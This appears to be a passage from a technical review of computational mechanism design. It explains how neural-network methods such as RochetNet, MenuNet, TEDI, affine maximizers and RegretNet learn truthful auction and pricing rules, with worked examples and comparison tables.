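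### Separable problems often split into one-agent problems

Separability has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Suppose the designer's objective is also a sum with one term for each agent:

u_0(x, p; t) = Σ_i g_i(x_i, p_i; t).

Revenue has this form, and so does the sum of the agents' values. Truthfulness and individual rationality restrict each agent's menu separately, and separability removes the only constraint that linked the menus. For each combination of reports t_−i by the others, the designer can therefore choose the menu for agent i that maximizes

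E[g_i(x_i, p_i; t) | t_−i],

without considering what the other agents receive. Doing this for every agent solves the whole problem.

If revenue is the objective and the agents' types are independent, the others' reports contain no information about agent i, so agent i's best menu is the same whatever they report. For example, suppose a seller offers photographs A and B as digital files to a thousand buyers, whose values for each photograph are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The buyers do not compete for the files, and the best mechanism offers each buyer the optimal single-buyer menu from the section on bilinear valuations.

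If types are correlated, the others' reports help the designer predict agent i's type. Suppose two buyers each value a file at 5 or 8 dollars. Both values are high with probability 1/3, both are low with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. A seller who must set one price in advance charges 5 dollars and always sells, since a price of 8 would earn only 4 on average. A seller who can use the other buyer's report does better:

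- If the other buyer reports 8, this buyer's value is 8 with probability 2/3. A price of 8 earns 5.33 on average, so the seller charges 8.
- If the other buyer reports 5, this buyer's value is 8 with probability 1/3. A price of 8 earns only 2.67, so the seller charges 5.

Average revenue per buyer rises from $5 to about $5.17. The seller still solves a one-agent problem for each buyer, but the probabilities now depend on the other buyer's report.

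The others' bids are even more useful to a seller who knows nothing about demand in advance. Goldberg and colleagues found randomized truthful auctions of digital goods whose profit is always within roughly a constant factor of the profit from the best fixed price. They also proved that no deterministic truthful auction can achieve this.

Any remaining interaction between what different agents receive must come from the designer's objective, usually through costs. Hartline writes profit as Σ_i p_i − c(x), where c(x) is the cost of serving the agents. The problem still splits into one problem per agent if c(x) is a sum of separate costs, such as the cost of printing a copy for each buyer, but not if the agents share a cost.

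In Hartline's example, a live video provider leases network links between the source and the viewers. Each link has a fixed cost, however many viewers it serves. *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) treats the same problem for a designer who wants to maximize the sum of values minus cost.

Suppose two viewers have independent values uniform between 0 and 1, and the only cost is 0.50 dollars for a link that both need. As in Myerson's auction, the provider maximizes the sum of virtual values minus cost. A viewer with value t has a virtual value of 2t − 1, so values of 0.7 and 0.6 give virtual values of 0.4 and 0.2. Neither covers the cost of the link alone, but together they do, so the provider serves both. The price for viewer 1 depends on viewer 2's value, t_2:

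| Viewer 2's value | Price for viewer 1 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Between 0.50 and 0.75 | 1.25 − t_2 |
| Above 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the viewers' values are 0.7 and 0.6, viewer 1 pays 0.65 and viewer 2 pays 0.55, which leaves a profit of 0.70. When one viewer reports a higher value, the other's price falls, because the higher report helps pay for the link. In an auction of a single photograph, a higher report would raise the other's price.

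### Replacing a constraint with a penalty

Costs can also represent what is impossible. Hartline describes the sale of a single item with the cost function

c(x) = 0 if Σ_i x_i ≤ 1, and ∞ otherwise.

Ma and colleagues credit the general method to *Profit Maximization in Mechanism Design* (Hartline and Karlin, 2007), a chapter of the textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory*. Let X_0 be the set of feasible outcomes, and let X_i be the set of local outcomes for agent i that occur in X_0. The designer replaces X_0 with the product X_1 × ... × X_n and subtracts an infinite penalty from the objective for every outcome outside X_0.

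The new problem has separable outcomes and the same solution as the original. The agents' preferences do not change, so every truthful mechanism for the original problem remains truthful and keeps the same value for the designer. Any mechanism that selects an impossible outcome with positive probability now has a value of −∞, so it cannot be optimal. The penalty has no effect on outcomes with probability zero, such as those that follow an exact tie between two buyers, so the designer still needs a rule for breaking ties.

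However, the penalty moves the agents' interaction from the constraint to the objective. Whether buyer 1's purchase incurs the penalty depends on what buyer 2 buys, so the penalty is not a sum of separate terms for each agent, and the problem no longer splits into one-agent problems.

### The designer must be able to deliver

If a penalty is finite, the best mechanism may select an outcome outside X_0. Ma and colleagues therefore distinguish between weak and strong restrictions. Under a weak restriction, the designer dislikes some combinations but has committed to carrying them out if the agents' choices lead to them. Under a strong restriction, the designer cannot make this commitment.

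A seller who has one print of a photograph but can order a second at high cost faces a weak restriction, and the penalty is the cost of the second print. A seller with one signed original by a dead artist faces a strong restriction, because no penalty makes a second original available. This seller can still use a penalty to calculate the best mechanism, but only if the resulting mechanism never sells the photograph twice.

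The example with two uniform buyers shows how large the penalty has to be. Suppose the seller pays λ dollars for selling the photograph to both. It is then worth serving both buyers when each has a virtual value above λ, which means a value above (1 + λ)/2. For λ between 0 and 1, this happens with probability (1 − λ)²/4, and the highest expected revenue after the penalty is

5/12 + (1 − λ)³/12.

| Penalty λ | Highest revenue after the penalty | Probability of selling twice |
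|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.4271 | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 0.4168 | 0.25% |
| 1 or more | 0.4167 | 0 |

The penalty is exact when λ is at least 1, because no virtual value exceeds 1. When λ is just below 1, the calculated revenue is almost correct, but the mechanism may still be unusable. At λ = 0.9, the calculation overstates revenue by less than $0.0001, but a seller with one original would have to break a promise in one in 400 auctions.

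For a single item and buyers with independent values, a penalty equal to the highest possible value is always enough. If there are finitely many types and the designer can use lotteries, a large enough finite penalty on each excess unit is also exact, by a standard result in linear programming. The required size depends on how much revenue an additional unit could add, which the designer may not know before solving the problem. With infinitely many types and several goods, a finite penalty may give only an approximation.

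### Why a very large penalty does not solve the problem

The optimum is 5/12 for every penalty λ above 1, but when λ is very large, it may be hard for a computer to find by improving prices in small steps.

Suppose the computer starts with the same fixed price r for both buyers. Expected revenue minus the penalty is

2r(1 − r) − λ(1 − r)²,

which is largest at r = (1 + λ)/(2 + λ), where it equals 1/(2 + λ). With λ = 1, the best fixed price is 2/3 and the result is 1/3. With λ = 100, the best fixed price is about 0.99 and the result is less than 0.01. The large penalty pushes the computer towards selling almost nothing. To reach 5/12, it has to discover that each buyer's price should depend on the other's report.

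Even close to the optimum, small pricing errors are expensive when λ is large. Suppose each buyer's price is either 1/2 or 0.01 below the other buyer's report, whichever is larger. Both buyers then accept with probability of about 0.0099. The expected cost is about 0.01 when λ = 1, but about 0.99 when λ = 100, which is more than twice the revenue of the optimal auction. The computer can avoid this by setting prices slightly too high, but the photograph then remains unsold when the two values are close.

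The average penalty is also difficult to estimate. If the computer simulates 100 auctions with these prices, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them sells the photograph twice, and the estimated penalty is then zero. With λ = 100, each double sale adds 1 dollar to the estimated average penalty, so the estimate can change sharply from one sample to the next. Other methods avoid this difficulty by building the supply limit into the mechanism.

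## What can a learning method do when all three assumptions hold?

If utility is quasi-linear, valuations are bilinear and outcomes are separable, the designer can carry out whatever the agents choose from their menus, and so only has to find the best menus. A computer can start with arbitrary menus and improve them in many small steps. With finitely many types, the designer could use linear programming instead, but the programs soon become very large. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports one for two bidders, three items and five possible values per item. It had about 100,000 variables and 4 million constraints and took 69 hours to solve.

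### Learned lists of priced outcomes

For a single buyer, Dütting and colleagues built RochetNet, which represents the buyer's indirect utility as a maximum of K planes and zero:

U(t) = max(0, α_1·t + β_1, ..., α_K·t + β_K).

Each plane is an option on a menu. The entries of α_k are the probabilities of getting each good, and −β_k is the price. The zero stands for buying nothing. A maximum of planes is convex, so the mechanism is truthful for any values of α_k and β_k. The standard version has 1,000 planes.

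The computer draws many random buyers, calculates how average revenue would respond to a small change in each number, and adjusts the numbers accordingly. This is difficult because the buyer's choice is abrupt. If a photograph costs 4 dollars and a buyer values it at 6, raising the price slightly increases revenue until the price passes 6 and the buyer leaves. During training, RochetNet replaces this choice with a softened one, in which the buyer picks item k with a probability proportional to exp(κ·u_k), where u_k is the utility of the item. With κ = 1, the buyer in the example buys with probability 88 percent at 4 dollars and 87 percent at 4.10, so the calculation takes into account the sales lost to higher prices. With κ = 5, the probability at 4 dollars is more than 99.99 percent. RochetNet uses κ = 1,000. After training, the buyer gets the best item, and the mechanism is exactly truthful.

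*Computer-aided mechanism design* (Shen, Tang and Zuo, 2018) presents a similar method, now known as MenuNet. (An unrelated method for matching markets, *MenuNet* (2026), has the same name.) One network produces the list of items and prices, and a second makes the buyer's choice. The second network needs no training if the designer knows how utility depends on the type. If not, the designer can replace it with a model of buyers' behaviour estimated from past sales.

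Both methods come close to the optimal revenue in these two-good tests. When the two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, MenuNet's menu earns more than 99.999 percent of the optimal revenue of 0.5492. RochetNet comes within 0.001 of the optimum for a buyer who wants only one of two goods and values each at between 2 and 3 dollars. The best menu there sells either good for 2.282 dollars and a coin toss between them for 2.115 dollars.

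Learned menus have also led to new theorems. Shen and colleagues limited the menu for two goods with uniformly distributed values to three options, including buying nothing. Their method returned an asymmetric menu, although the two goods are interchangeable. They then proved that the best such menu sells one of the goods for 2/3 and the pair for 5/6, but never the other good alone. Its expected revenue is 59/108, or about 0.546.

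### When a list becomes too long

Suppose a seller has m goods, and a buyer values each at 0 or 1 dollar with equal probability, independently of the others. The best mechanism charges 1 dollar for each good (or 0.999 to avoid ties). The buyer takes every good worth 1 dollar and pays its full value, so the seller earns m/2 dollars on average.

A list needs 2^m items to do this, one for each set of goods the buyer may want. If two buyers who want different sets got the same item, they would have to want equally many goods, because each pays 1 dollar per good they want. The item would also have to contain both sets. A buyer who wants all the goods in both sets could then buy it for less than its full value, and the seller would lose revenue.

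For 10 goods, the list has 1,024 items, and for 40 goods it has about 1.1 trillion. A pricing rule needs only m numbers, the prices of the goods:

p(x) = x_1 + ... + x_m.

Ma and colleagues use this example to motivate their method, TEDI ("Truthful, Expressive, and Dimension-Insensitive approach"), which learns a pricing rule instead of a list.

### A convex network for prices

TEDI gives agent i the pricing rule

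p_i(x_i; t_−i) = c_i(x_i) + f(x_i, t_−i) − f(0, t_−i),

where f is the output of a neural network. Subtracting f(0, t_−i) makes "nothing" free, which ensures individual rationality. The network is built so that f is always convex in x_i.

Each layer of the network calculates weighted sums, divides them into groups and passes on the largest sum in each group. The sums in the first layer are linear in x_i and therefore convex. Maximums and positively weighted sums of convex functions are also convex, so f is convex if all weights after the first layer are positive. A second network calculates the weights from the other agents' reports, and the weights can depend on those reports in any way.

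For example, a single group of two sums can represent the optimal prices for two uniform goods A and B:

p(x) = max(0.667x_A + 0.195x_B, 0.195x_A + 0.667x_B).

This charges 0.667 for either good and 0.862 for the pair.

This step relies on quasi-linear utility and bilinear valuations. Without them, a designer can lose something by considering only prices for which p_i − c_i is convex. Suppose that paying p dollars reduces a buyer's utility by p². A convex pricing rule could not reproduce a fixed price of 1 dollar for a photograph, because it would also have to sell a half chance of getting it for at most 0.50 dollars. A buyer who values the photograph at 1.25 would prefer the half chance, with a utility of at least 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375, to the whole photograph, with a utility of 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. TEDI would still be truthful for such buyers if it found their best choices, but it might miss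 the best mechanism.

### Finding an agent's choice

With a list, the computer finds the best item by comparing them all. With a pricing rule, it has to search the whole set of local outcomes for the x_i that maximizes

x_i·t_i − f(x_i, t_−i) + f(0, t_−i).

The term c_i(x_i) cancels because it appears in both the valuation and the price. The remaining utility is concave in x_i, so the computer can increase it in small steps without getting stuck on a lower peak. For example, if a chance x of getting a photograph costs 5x² dollars, a buyer with a value of 6 has a utility of 6x − 5x², which rises until x = 0.6 and then falls.

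Without a bilinear valuation, this search can fail. Suppose a buyer values an amount x of a good at exp(x) − 1 and pays 1.60 dollars per unit. The buyer's utility is 0 for buying nothing, −0.15 for half a unit and 0.12 for a whole unit. A search that starts near zero ends at zero, although the buyer would prefer a whole unit. The mechanism is no longer truthful, because the buyer might get the whole unit by reporting a different type.

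TEDI's truthfulness also depends on how precisely it finds the peak. Ma and colleagues took 5,000 steps for each set of reports and estimated that the remaining error in an agent's utility was less than one millionth, so an agent cannot gain more than that by lying.

Outcome separability matters here because the computer searches for each agent's best outcome without considering the others, so the results might otherwise be incompatible.

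### Training with a softened choice

During training, TEDI also softens the agents' choices, but there are now infinitely many possible outcomes. It draws agent i's outcome at random with a probability density proportional to

exp(β·u_i(x_i)).

In the example with a price of 5x², the buyer's choices are approximately normal, with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1/√(10β), which is 0.1 for β = 10 and 0.014 for β = 512.

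To improve the prices, the computer needs to know how the designer's average utility changes with the network's parameters θ. Changing a price affects both what agents pay for a given outcome and which outcomes they choose. Ma and colleagues separate the two effects:

∇E[u_0] = E[∇u_0] + Cov(u_0, Σ_i β_i·∇u_i),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The first term is the effect of the new prices if choices stay the same. The covariance captures the change in choices. If a price change lowers an agent's utility from some outcome more than from the average outcome, the agent chooses it less often. This hurts the designer if the outcome was more profitable than average.

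Suppose the price in the example is θx², and θ is currently 5. If the buyer still bought a 60 percent chance, a small increase in θ would raise revenue by 0.36 times that increase. For large β, the covariance is about −0.72, and adding it to 0.36 gives a total effect of about −0.36. We can check this directly, because the buyer's best choice is x = 3/θ. Revenue is therefore θ·(3/θ)² = 9/θ, whose derivative at θ = 5 is −9/25 = −0.36.

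The covariance formula doesn't require quasi-linear utility or bilinear valuations, but it does require outcome separability, because it treats the agents' outcomes as independent random draws. If some combinations of outcomes were impossible, the draws would sometimes produce them, and giving them an infinite penalty would make the average meaningless.

### Sampling with Langevin steps

The computer can estimate the right-hand side of the formula from two random outcomes for each agent, but it cannot easily draw outcomes from this density directly. TEDI instead keeps the outcomes it drew earlier and repeatedly adjusts them:

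new x_i = x_i + η·(slope of u_i at x_i) + √(2η/β_i)·ε,

where η is a small step size and ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. These are called Langevin steps. The slope pulls an outcome towards the agent's favourite, and the noise keeps the outcomes spread out. Each update changes the prices only slightly, so a few steps are enough to adapt the old outcomes to the new prices. Ma and colleagues took two steps per update with one buyer and 16 with several.

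This works quickly because the agent's utility has a single peak, which again requires convexity. With several peaks, the outcomes could stay near the wrong one for a long time. When Ma and colleagues replaced the convex network with an ordinary one, the mechanism earned nothing in 11 of 12 test problems.

Training takes 5,000 updates, using 65,536 randomly drawn sets of types. During training, β gradually rises to 512, or to 4,096 for a single buyer with binary values, so the softened choices move closer to the agents' real ones.

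### Results with one buyer

Ma and colleagues compared TEDI with their own version of MenuNet, which uses a finite menu and is equivalent to RochetNet here. They also calculated the revenue from selling the goods separately or only as a complete bundle, at the best prices. "Binary" goods are worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and "uniform" goods are worth between 0 and 1.

| Goods | TEDI | Finite menu | Bundle only | Separate sale |
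|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 uniform | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.544 | 0.500 |
| 10 uniform | 3.462 | 3.447 | 3.448 | 2.500 |
| 20 uniform | 7.525 | 7.526 | 7.525 | 5.000 |
| 10 binary | 4.91 | 4.06 | 3.31 | 5 (optimal) |
| 20 binary | 9.79 | 6.57 | 6.94 | 10 (optimal) |
| 40 binary | 19.64 | 13.70 | 14.76 | 20 (optimal) |

With binary goods, TEDI earns about 98 percent of the optimum, and the finite menu earns between 66 and 81 percent. The finite menu's length explains only a small part of the difference. For 10 goods, it had 832 items instead of the full 1,024. A seller could shorten the full menu to 832 items by deleting 192 of the 252 five-good bundles. A buyer who wanted a deleted bundle would then buy four of its goods and pay 1 dollar less, which would lower average revenue by 192/1,024 of a dollar, to about 4.81 dollars. The learned finite menu earned only 4.06 dollars, so most of its shortfall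 came from training. With 20 and 40 goods, it earned less than a menu offering only the complete bundle.

The experiment therefore shows that a pricing rule is easier to train than a list, but it doesn't rule out that a list of this length could do well. Binary goods also suit TEDI because the best pricing rule for them is linear. A simplified version of TEDI, whose network takes a single maximum, did even better with 10 binary goods, earning 4.96. But with 10 uniform goods it earned only 2.49, about as much as selling them separately.

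With 20 uniform goods, TEDI has no advantage. The buyer's total value is usually close to 10, so a single price for the full bundle already works well, and the three best methods differ by no more than the sampling error. With 10 uniform goods, the general pricing rule for uniform values, proved optimal for up to six goods, earns 3.475. TEDI achieves about half of that rule's gain over selling only the bundle. TEDI charges about 1.20 dollars for a single good, more than any buyer would pay, while the general rule charges 0.91.

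### Results with several buyers

The other experiments concern goods that the seller can reproduce. Making the first copy of a good has a production cost, and every copy has a copying cost. For lotteries, the seller's profit is

Σ_i p_i − Σ_j [c_prod·max_i x_ij + c_copy·Σ_i x_ij].

The maximum appears because the seller can use the same random draw for all buyers, so the probability of having to produce good j equals the highest probability that any one buyer receives it.

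The competing methods include GemNet, which learns a finite menu for each buyer from the other buyers' reports, and a learned affine maximizer. The table gives the average profit with three buyers. "Correlated" means that the buyers' values for a good have a common component.

| Values and goods | Cost | TEDI | GemNet | Affine maximizer | Separate sale | Bundle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
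| Uniform, 2 | Production, 1 | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.221 | 0.260 | 0 |
| Uniform, 10 | Production, 1 | 1.729 | 1.481 | 1.205 | 1.302 | 0.362 |
| Uniform, 30 | Production, 1 | 5.877 | 5.202 | 5.129 | 3.906 | 5.331 |
| Binary, 10 | Production, 1 | 5.809 | 1.331 | 1.812 | 6.251 | 0 |
| Correlated, 10 | Production, 1 | 2.240 | 1.789 | 1.702 | 1.498 | 1.403 |
| Uniform, 10 | Copying, 0.50 | 2.199 | 1.285 | 0.309 | 1.875 | 0.471 |
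| Correlated, 10 | Copying, 0.50 | 1.410 | 0.635 | 0.229 | 1.189 | 0.332 |

GemNet does slightly better with two goods, but TEDI does better as the number of goods grows. Selling each good separately does best with binary values, where it is optimal. If k of the three buyers value a good at 1 dollar, the seller can collect k dollars and pay the production cost of 1 dollar. The average of k is 1.5 and at least one buyer wants the good with probability 7/8, so the average profit is 1.5 − 0.875 = 0.625 dollars per good. This is the entire gain from trade, and TEDI earns 93 percent of it.

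The setting with uniform values and a copying cost reduces to a one-buyer problem, because the buyers' types are independent and each copy has its own cost. TEDI earned 0.733 per buyer with three buyers, and Ma and colleagues found almost the same figure, 0.731, with ten. These results test how well the methods handle many goods, but not interaction between buyers.

RegretNet, which penalizes profitable lies without ruling them out, sometimes earned more than TEDI. With 10 uniform goods and a production cost, it earned 1.905, but buyers could gain 0.041 on average by lying, so its result is not comparable to TEDI's.

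### Buying from several sellers

Ma and colleagues also tested TEDI on procurement. A magazine, for example, might want to buy 10 or 20 different illustrations from three artists who can each supply all of them. Each artist's cost for each illustration is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the artist's type lists these costs as negative values. In the indivisible case, one copy of each illustration is worth 1 dollar to the magazine and further copies are worthless. In the divisible case, the magazine can buy any amount from each artist, and a total amount s is worth 1 − exp(−s).

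| Problem | TEDI | GemNet | Affine maximizer | Separate purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indivisible, 10 | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.15 | 5.31 |
| Indivisible, 20 | 11.15 | 8.81 | 10.01 | 10.63 |
| Divisible, 10 | 2.80 | 2.51 | 1.27 | 2.56 |
| Divisible, 20 | 5.73 | 3.91 | 3.20 | 5.13 |

A designer with 20 goods can always divide them into two groups of 10 and run the same mechanism on each group. TEDI's result for 20 goods is slightly more than twice its result for 10. GemNet's result for 20 is much less than twice its result for 10, so running the 10-good GemNet mechanism on each group would have been better than training one for all 20.

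The indivisible case resembles an auction of scarce goods because buying a second copy is wasteful, but outcomes remain separable.

### Computing time

With three buyers and 10 goods, training TEDI took 1,731 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 1,025 for GemNet and 708 for the affine maximizer. Ma and colleagues report that with 30 goods, TEDI took 2,965 seconds, GemNet 6,505 and the affine maximizer 2,837.

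In the 10-good case, the Langevin steps took more than 60 percent of TEDI's time. They also make training on more data slow and memory-intensive, because the computer has to store and update outcomes for every set of types in the sample. With a smaller sample, the prices may fit the sampled buyers too closely and work less well for new ones. For several buyers, the computation needed to evaluate the network grows with the cube of the number of goods, so TEDI avoids exponential growth but still needs a lot of computation for very large problems.

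### How strong is the evidence?

The comparison favours TEDI in that Ma and colleagues built it for reproducible goods, but had to adapt GemNet, RegretNet and the affine maximizer, which were designed for scarce goods. They gave the methods similar computing resources and tuned GemNet and RegretNet further. When GemNet learned to sell nothing, they restarted it until it made a profit. Still, a specialist in one of the rival methods might get better results with it. For two uniform goods, the original MenuNet came closer to the optimum than either TEDI or the adapted finite menu.

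The most direct evidence for TEDI comes from comparing it with a version that uses the same price network but offers each buyer only a finite list of outcomes. With 10 binary goods, TEDI's revenue was 4.91, compared with 3.49 for the finite-list version. With three buyers, 10 uniform goods and a production cost, TEDI's profit was 1.73, compared with 1.42.

Ma and colleagues proved that TEDI is fully expressive: a large enough network with the right parameters can get arbitrarily close to the designer's best possible result. The theorem assumes that the designer never prefers lower payments and that no single type has positive probability. Binary values violate the second condition, but a linear rule with prices just below $1 is still almost optimal for them.

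The theorem does not guarantee that training finds this setting. With one buyer and no costs, maximizing revenue is a convex program in the indirect utility U but not in the network's weights, so training by small improvements may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis of mode connectivity that helps to explain why training often succeeds anyway. Mode connectivity means that paths exist between different solutions along which revenue stays almost as high. However, the analysis concerned methods that learn finite lists, and such paths can connect solutions that are not optimal.

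Researchers usually test learned mechanisms on problems with known solutions, then compare them with other methods on problems where the optimum is unknown, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes. TEDI does well on both kinds of test, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent test or an extension of it.

Another approach is to calculate an upper limit on revenue. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) mentions recent work that uses neural networks and duality to certify such limits. A certified limit for three buyers and 30 uniform goods would show how far TEDI's profit of 5.877 could be from the maximum.

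## How are mechanisms found when bidders share a limited supply?

TEDI, the price-learning method of the previous section, works only if the agents' choices can never conflict. Methods for scarce goods have to coordinate the buyers' outcomes, and so far each of them is not exactly truthful, cannot handle large problems, or covers only some of the truthful mechanisms.

Most of these methods share a test problem. Two buyers compete for two photographs, A and B, and there is only one original of each. Each buyer's value for each photograph is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a buyer values the pair at the sum of the two values. Selling the photographs in two separate second-price auctions earns 0.667 in total on average, and using two Myerson auctions with a reserve price of 1/2 earns 0.833. Nobody had found a formula for the best truthful auction by June 2026, when *Duality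 for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) gave an upper limit on its revenue.

### Linear programs over finite types

Suppose each value can take only k levels. A mechanism is then a finite table. For every combination of types t, it lists each buyer's probability x_ij(t) of getting item j and payment p_i(t). Expected revenue, truthfulness, individual rationality and the supply limits

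Σ_i x_ij(t) ≤ 1 for every item j and every t

are all linear in these unknowns, so a standard solver can find the exact optimum.

The program is difficult to solve because it is large. In the test problem, each buyer has k² types, which gives k⁴ combinations with six unknowns each. For each buyer in every combination, the program needs a condition for each of the k² − 1 other types the buyer could claim, and one for staying out.

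| Levels per value | Combinations of types | Unknowns | Truthfulness and participation conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 96 | 128 |
| 5 | 625 | 3,750 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 2 million |
| 50 | 6.25 million | 37.5 million | 31 billion |

Jiang and colleagues could solve the program with 10 levels per value but not with 12. With a third item, the program took 69 hours even with five levels per value, as described in the previous section.

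Linear programming works for almost any problem with finitely many types and outcomes. The designer can give each feasible global outcome its own probability, so impossible outcomes never appear. For example, the tennis court that only two of three neighbours can use needs only four outcomes. Valuations can take any form, because the program uses only the number v_i(x, t_i) for each outcome x and type t_i.

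The designer can even drop the assumption of quasi-linear utility if payments come in whole dollars up to some limit. The designer then treats the payment as part of the outcome, and the program needs only each type's utility from each combination of allocation and payment. This allows for a risk-averse buyer, for example, but adds many unknowns to the program.

### Reduced forms and Border's condition

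A designer who only needs Bayesian incentive compatibility, where honesty has to be best only on average, can use a much smaller program. For each possible report, a risk-neutral buyer then cares only about the average probability of winning and the average payment. Economists call the list of these winning probabilities a reduced form.

The designer must then make sure that some auction can produce these probabilities. Suppose two buyers compete for one photograph, and each values it at 6 or 4 dollars with equal probability, independently of the other. Let Q(6) and Q(4) be either buyer's probability of winning when their value is 6 or 4. No auction can produce Q(6) = 0.8 and Q(4) = 0.1, even though the seller would sell the photograph only 90 percent of the time. A buyer with a value of 6 would have to win in 2 · ½ · 0.8 = 80 percent of all auctions, but such a buyer is present in only 75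 percent of them.

Kim Border proved in 1991 that this is the only kind of obstacle. A reduced form for one item is feasible exactly when, for every set of types,

(probability that the winner's type is in the set) ≤ (probability that at least one buyer's type is in the set).

In the example, this gives Q(6) ≤ 3/4, Q(4) ≤ 3/4 and Q(6) + Q(4) ≤ 1. The seller does best with Q(6) = 3/4 and Q(4) = 1/4. A buyer with a value of 4 pays 4 · 1/4 = 1 dollar on average. A buyer with a value of 6 could gain 6 · 1/4 − 1 = 0.50 dollars by claiming a value of 4, so the seller must leave that buyer a gain of 0.50 dollars and can charge 6 · 3/4 − 0.50 = 4 dollars on average. Expected revenue from the two buyers is 5 dollars.

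In the test problem with 10 levels per value, the reduced form and the average payments have 600 unknowns instead of 60,000. Border's condition adds an inequality for every set of types, but most of these inequalities are redundant. If the buyers are alike, the designer only has to check, for each threshold, the set of types whose winning probability exceeds it. In 2012, Yang Cai, Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg extended the approach to other feasible sets in which a computer can quickly find the outcome with the largest weighted total.

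A reduced form doesn't specify what happens for each combination of types, so it can't guarantee dominant-strategy truthfulness. Using one also requires buyers to share the designer's beliefs about each other and to have quasi-linear utility, with valuations that are linear in the winning probabilities. Requiring only Bayesian truthfulness, which is weaker, can raise revenue. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) cites an example by Andrew Yao in which the best Bayesian auction earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction.

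### Learned affine maximizers

An affine maximizer coordinates the buyers by choosing a global outcome directly. Before seeing any reports, the designer fixes a list of feasible global outcomes x^1, ..., x^K, their constants c_k and the buyers' weights w_i. The mechanism then selects the outcome k* that maximizes

c_k + Σ_i w_i·v_i(x_i^k, t_i),

and buyer i pays

p_i = (1/w_i)·[max_k (c_k + Σ_{j≠i} w_j·v_j(x_j^k, t_j)) − (c_{k*} + Σ_{j≠i} w_j·v_j(x_j^{k*}, t_j))].

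As in the VCG mechanism, buyer i pays the loss that their presence causes the others, but here the loss includes the constants and is converted into buyer i's dollars. The mechanism is exactly truthful for any list, weights and constants, so a computer can adjust all three to raise revenue. During training, the computer softens the choice of outcome as RochetNet softens a buyer's choice.

The supply limits hold because every outcome on the list respects them. To keep this true during training, the computer gives each item a score for every buyer and for "nobody", then converts the scores s into probabilities proportional to exp(s), which always total 100 percent. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for buyer 1, buyer 2 and nobody become probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9 percent.

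Earlier affine maximizers included every way of giving m whole items to n buyers or to nobody. There are (n + 1)^m such outcomes, which is 9 in the test problem but more than a million with three buyers and 10 items. Curry and colleagues instead learned a list of up to 4,096 outcomes, which could include lotteries. After training, their auction for the test problem used at most 10 of them, all without lotteries, and earned 0.868. Their auction for three buyers and 10 items used about 60.

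The unused outcomes still matter during training. Average revenue in the test problem was 0.772 when training started from a short random list, and 0.870 when it started from the initial versions of the outcomes that had survived an earlier run. A long list seems to help mainly because it is more likely to contain good starting points.

*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents AMenuNet, a neural network that produces the list, weights and constants from public descriptions of the buyers and items. The network does not take the buyers' reports as input, so the auction remains truthful. With three buyers and 10 uniform items, AMenuNet earned 5.590, compared with 5.345 for the directly learned list and 5.314 for separate Myerson auctions. The same network can also run auctions with more buyers or items than it was trained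 on.

The best auction may lie outside this class, because Roberts' theorem does not cover buyers who care only about their own items. A single photograph is enough to show this. Suppose buyer 1's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and buyer 2's value has the distribution F(t) = t² on the same interval. Their virtual values are 2t_1 − 1 and 3t_2/2 − 1/(2t_2). In Myerson's auction, buyer 1's price therefore depends on buyer 2's report as follows, once buyer 2's virtual value is positive:

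price = 1/2 + 3t_2/4 − 1/(4t_2).

Buyer 1's price is 0.533 for t_2 = 0.6, 0.788 for t_2 = 0.8 and 1 for t_2 = 1, so it rises more slowly as t_2 increases. An affine maximizer that gives the photograph to one of the two buyers compares w_1·t_1 + c_1 with w_2·t_2 + c_2, so buyer 1's price rises with t_2 at the constant rate w_2/w_1.

Like the VCG mechanism, affine maximizers need quasi-linear utility. They can be truthful without bilinear valuations, as long as the computer can calculate each buyer's value for each listed outcome. But if buyers care about particular combinations of items, a good list may have to include a large share of all possible outcomes, and comparing them one by one becomes too slow.

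### RegretNet

RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RochetNet, searches a much larger class of auctions. One network computes winning probabilities from all the reports, and another computes payments. The scores described above keep the probabilities within the supply limits, and the payment network never charges buyers more than the reported value of what they receive, but the design does not guarantee that the auction is truthful.

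The computer instead measures each buyer's regret, the average gain from the best possible lie when the others are honest:

rgt_i = E[max_{r_i} u_i(r_i, t_−i | t_i) − u_i(t_i, t_−i | t_i)].

An auction is truthful, except in cases with probability zero, exactly when every buyer's regret is zero. The computer maximizes revenue minus a penalty for regret, and increases the penalty while regret remains. To estimate regret, it starts from sampled types and adjusts possible lies in small steps to increase the buyer's gain from lying.

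RegretNet is faster than linear programming. It took just over nine hours to find an auction with low regret for the problem whose linear program took 69 hours. It is also more general than the affine maximizers, since it requires neither quasi-linear utility nor bilinear valuations. The version for budget-limited buyers, for example, works without quasi-linear utility.

The drawback is that the revenue figures assume that buyers report their values honestly, which the auction does not fully encourage. In an extreme example, two buyers with uniform values compete for one photograph, and the buyer who reports the higher value wins and pays that amount. If both reported honestly, the seller would earn 2/3, compared with 5/12 in the best truthful auction. But the winner could always have saved the difference between the two values by reporting less, so each buyer's regret averages 1/6. Buyers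 who realize this will report half their values, and the seller will earn only 1/3.

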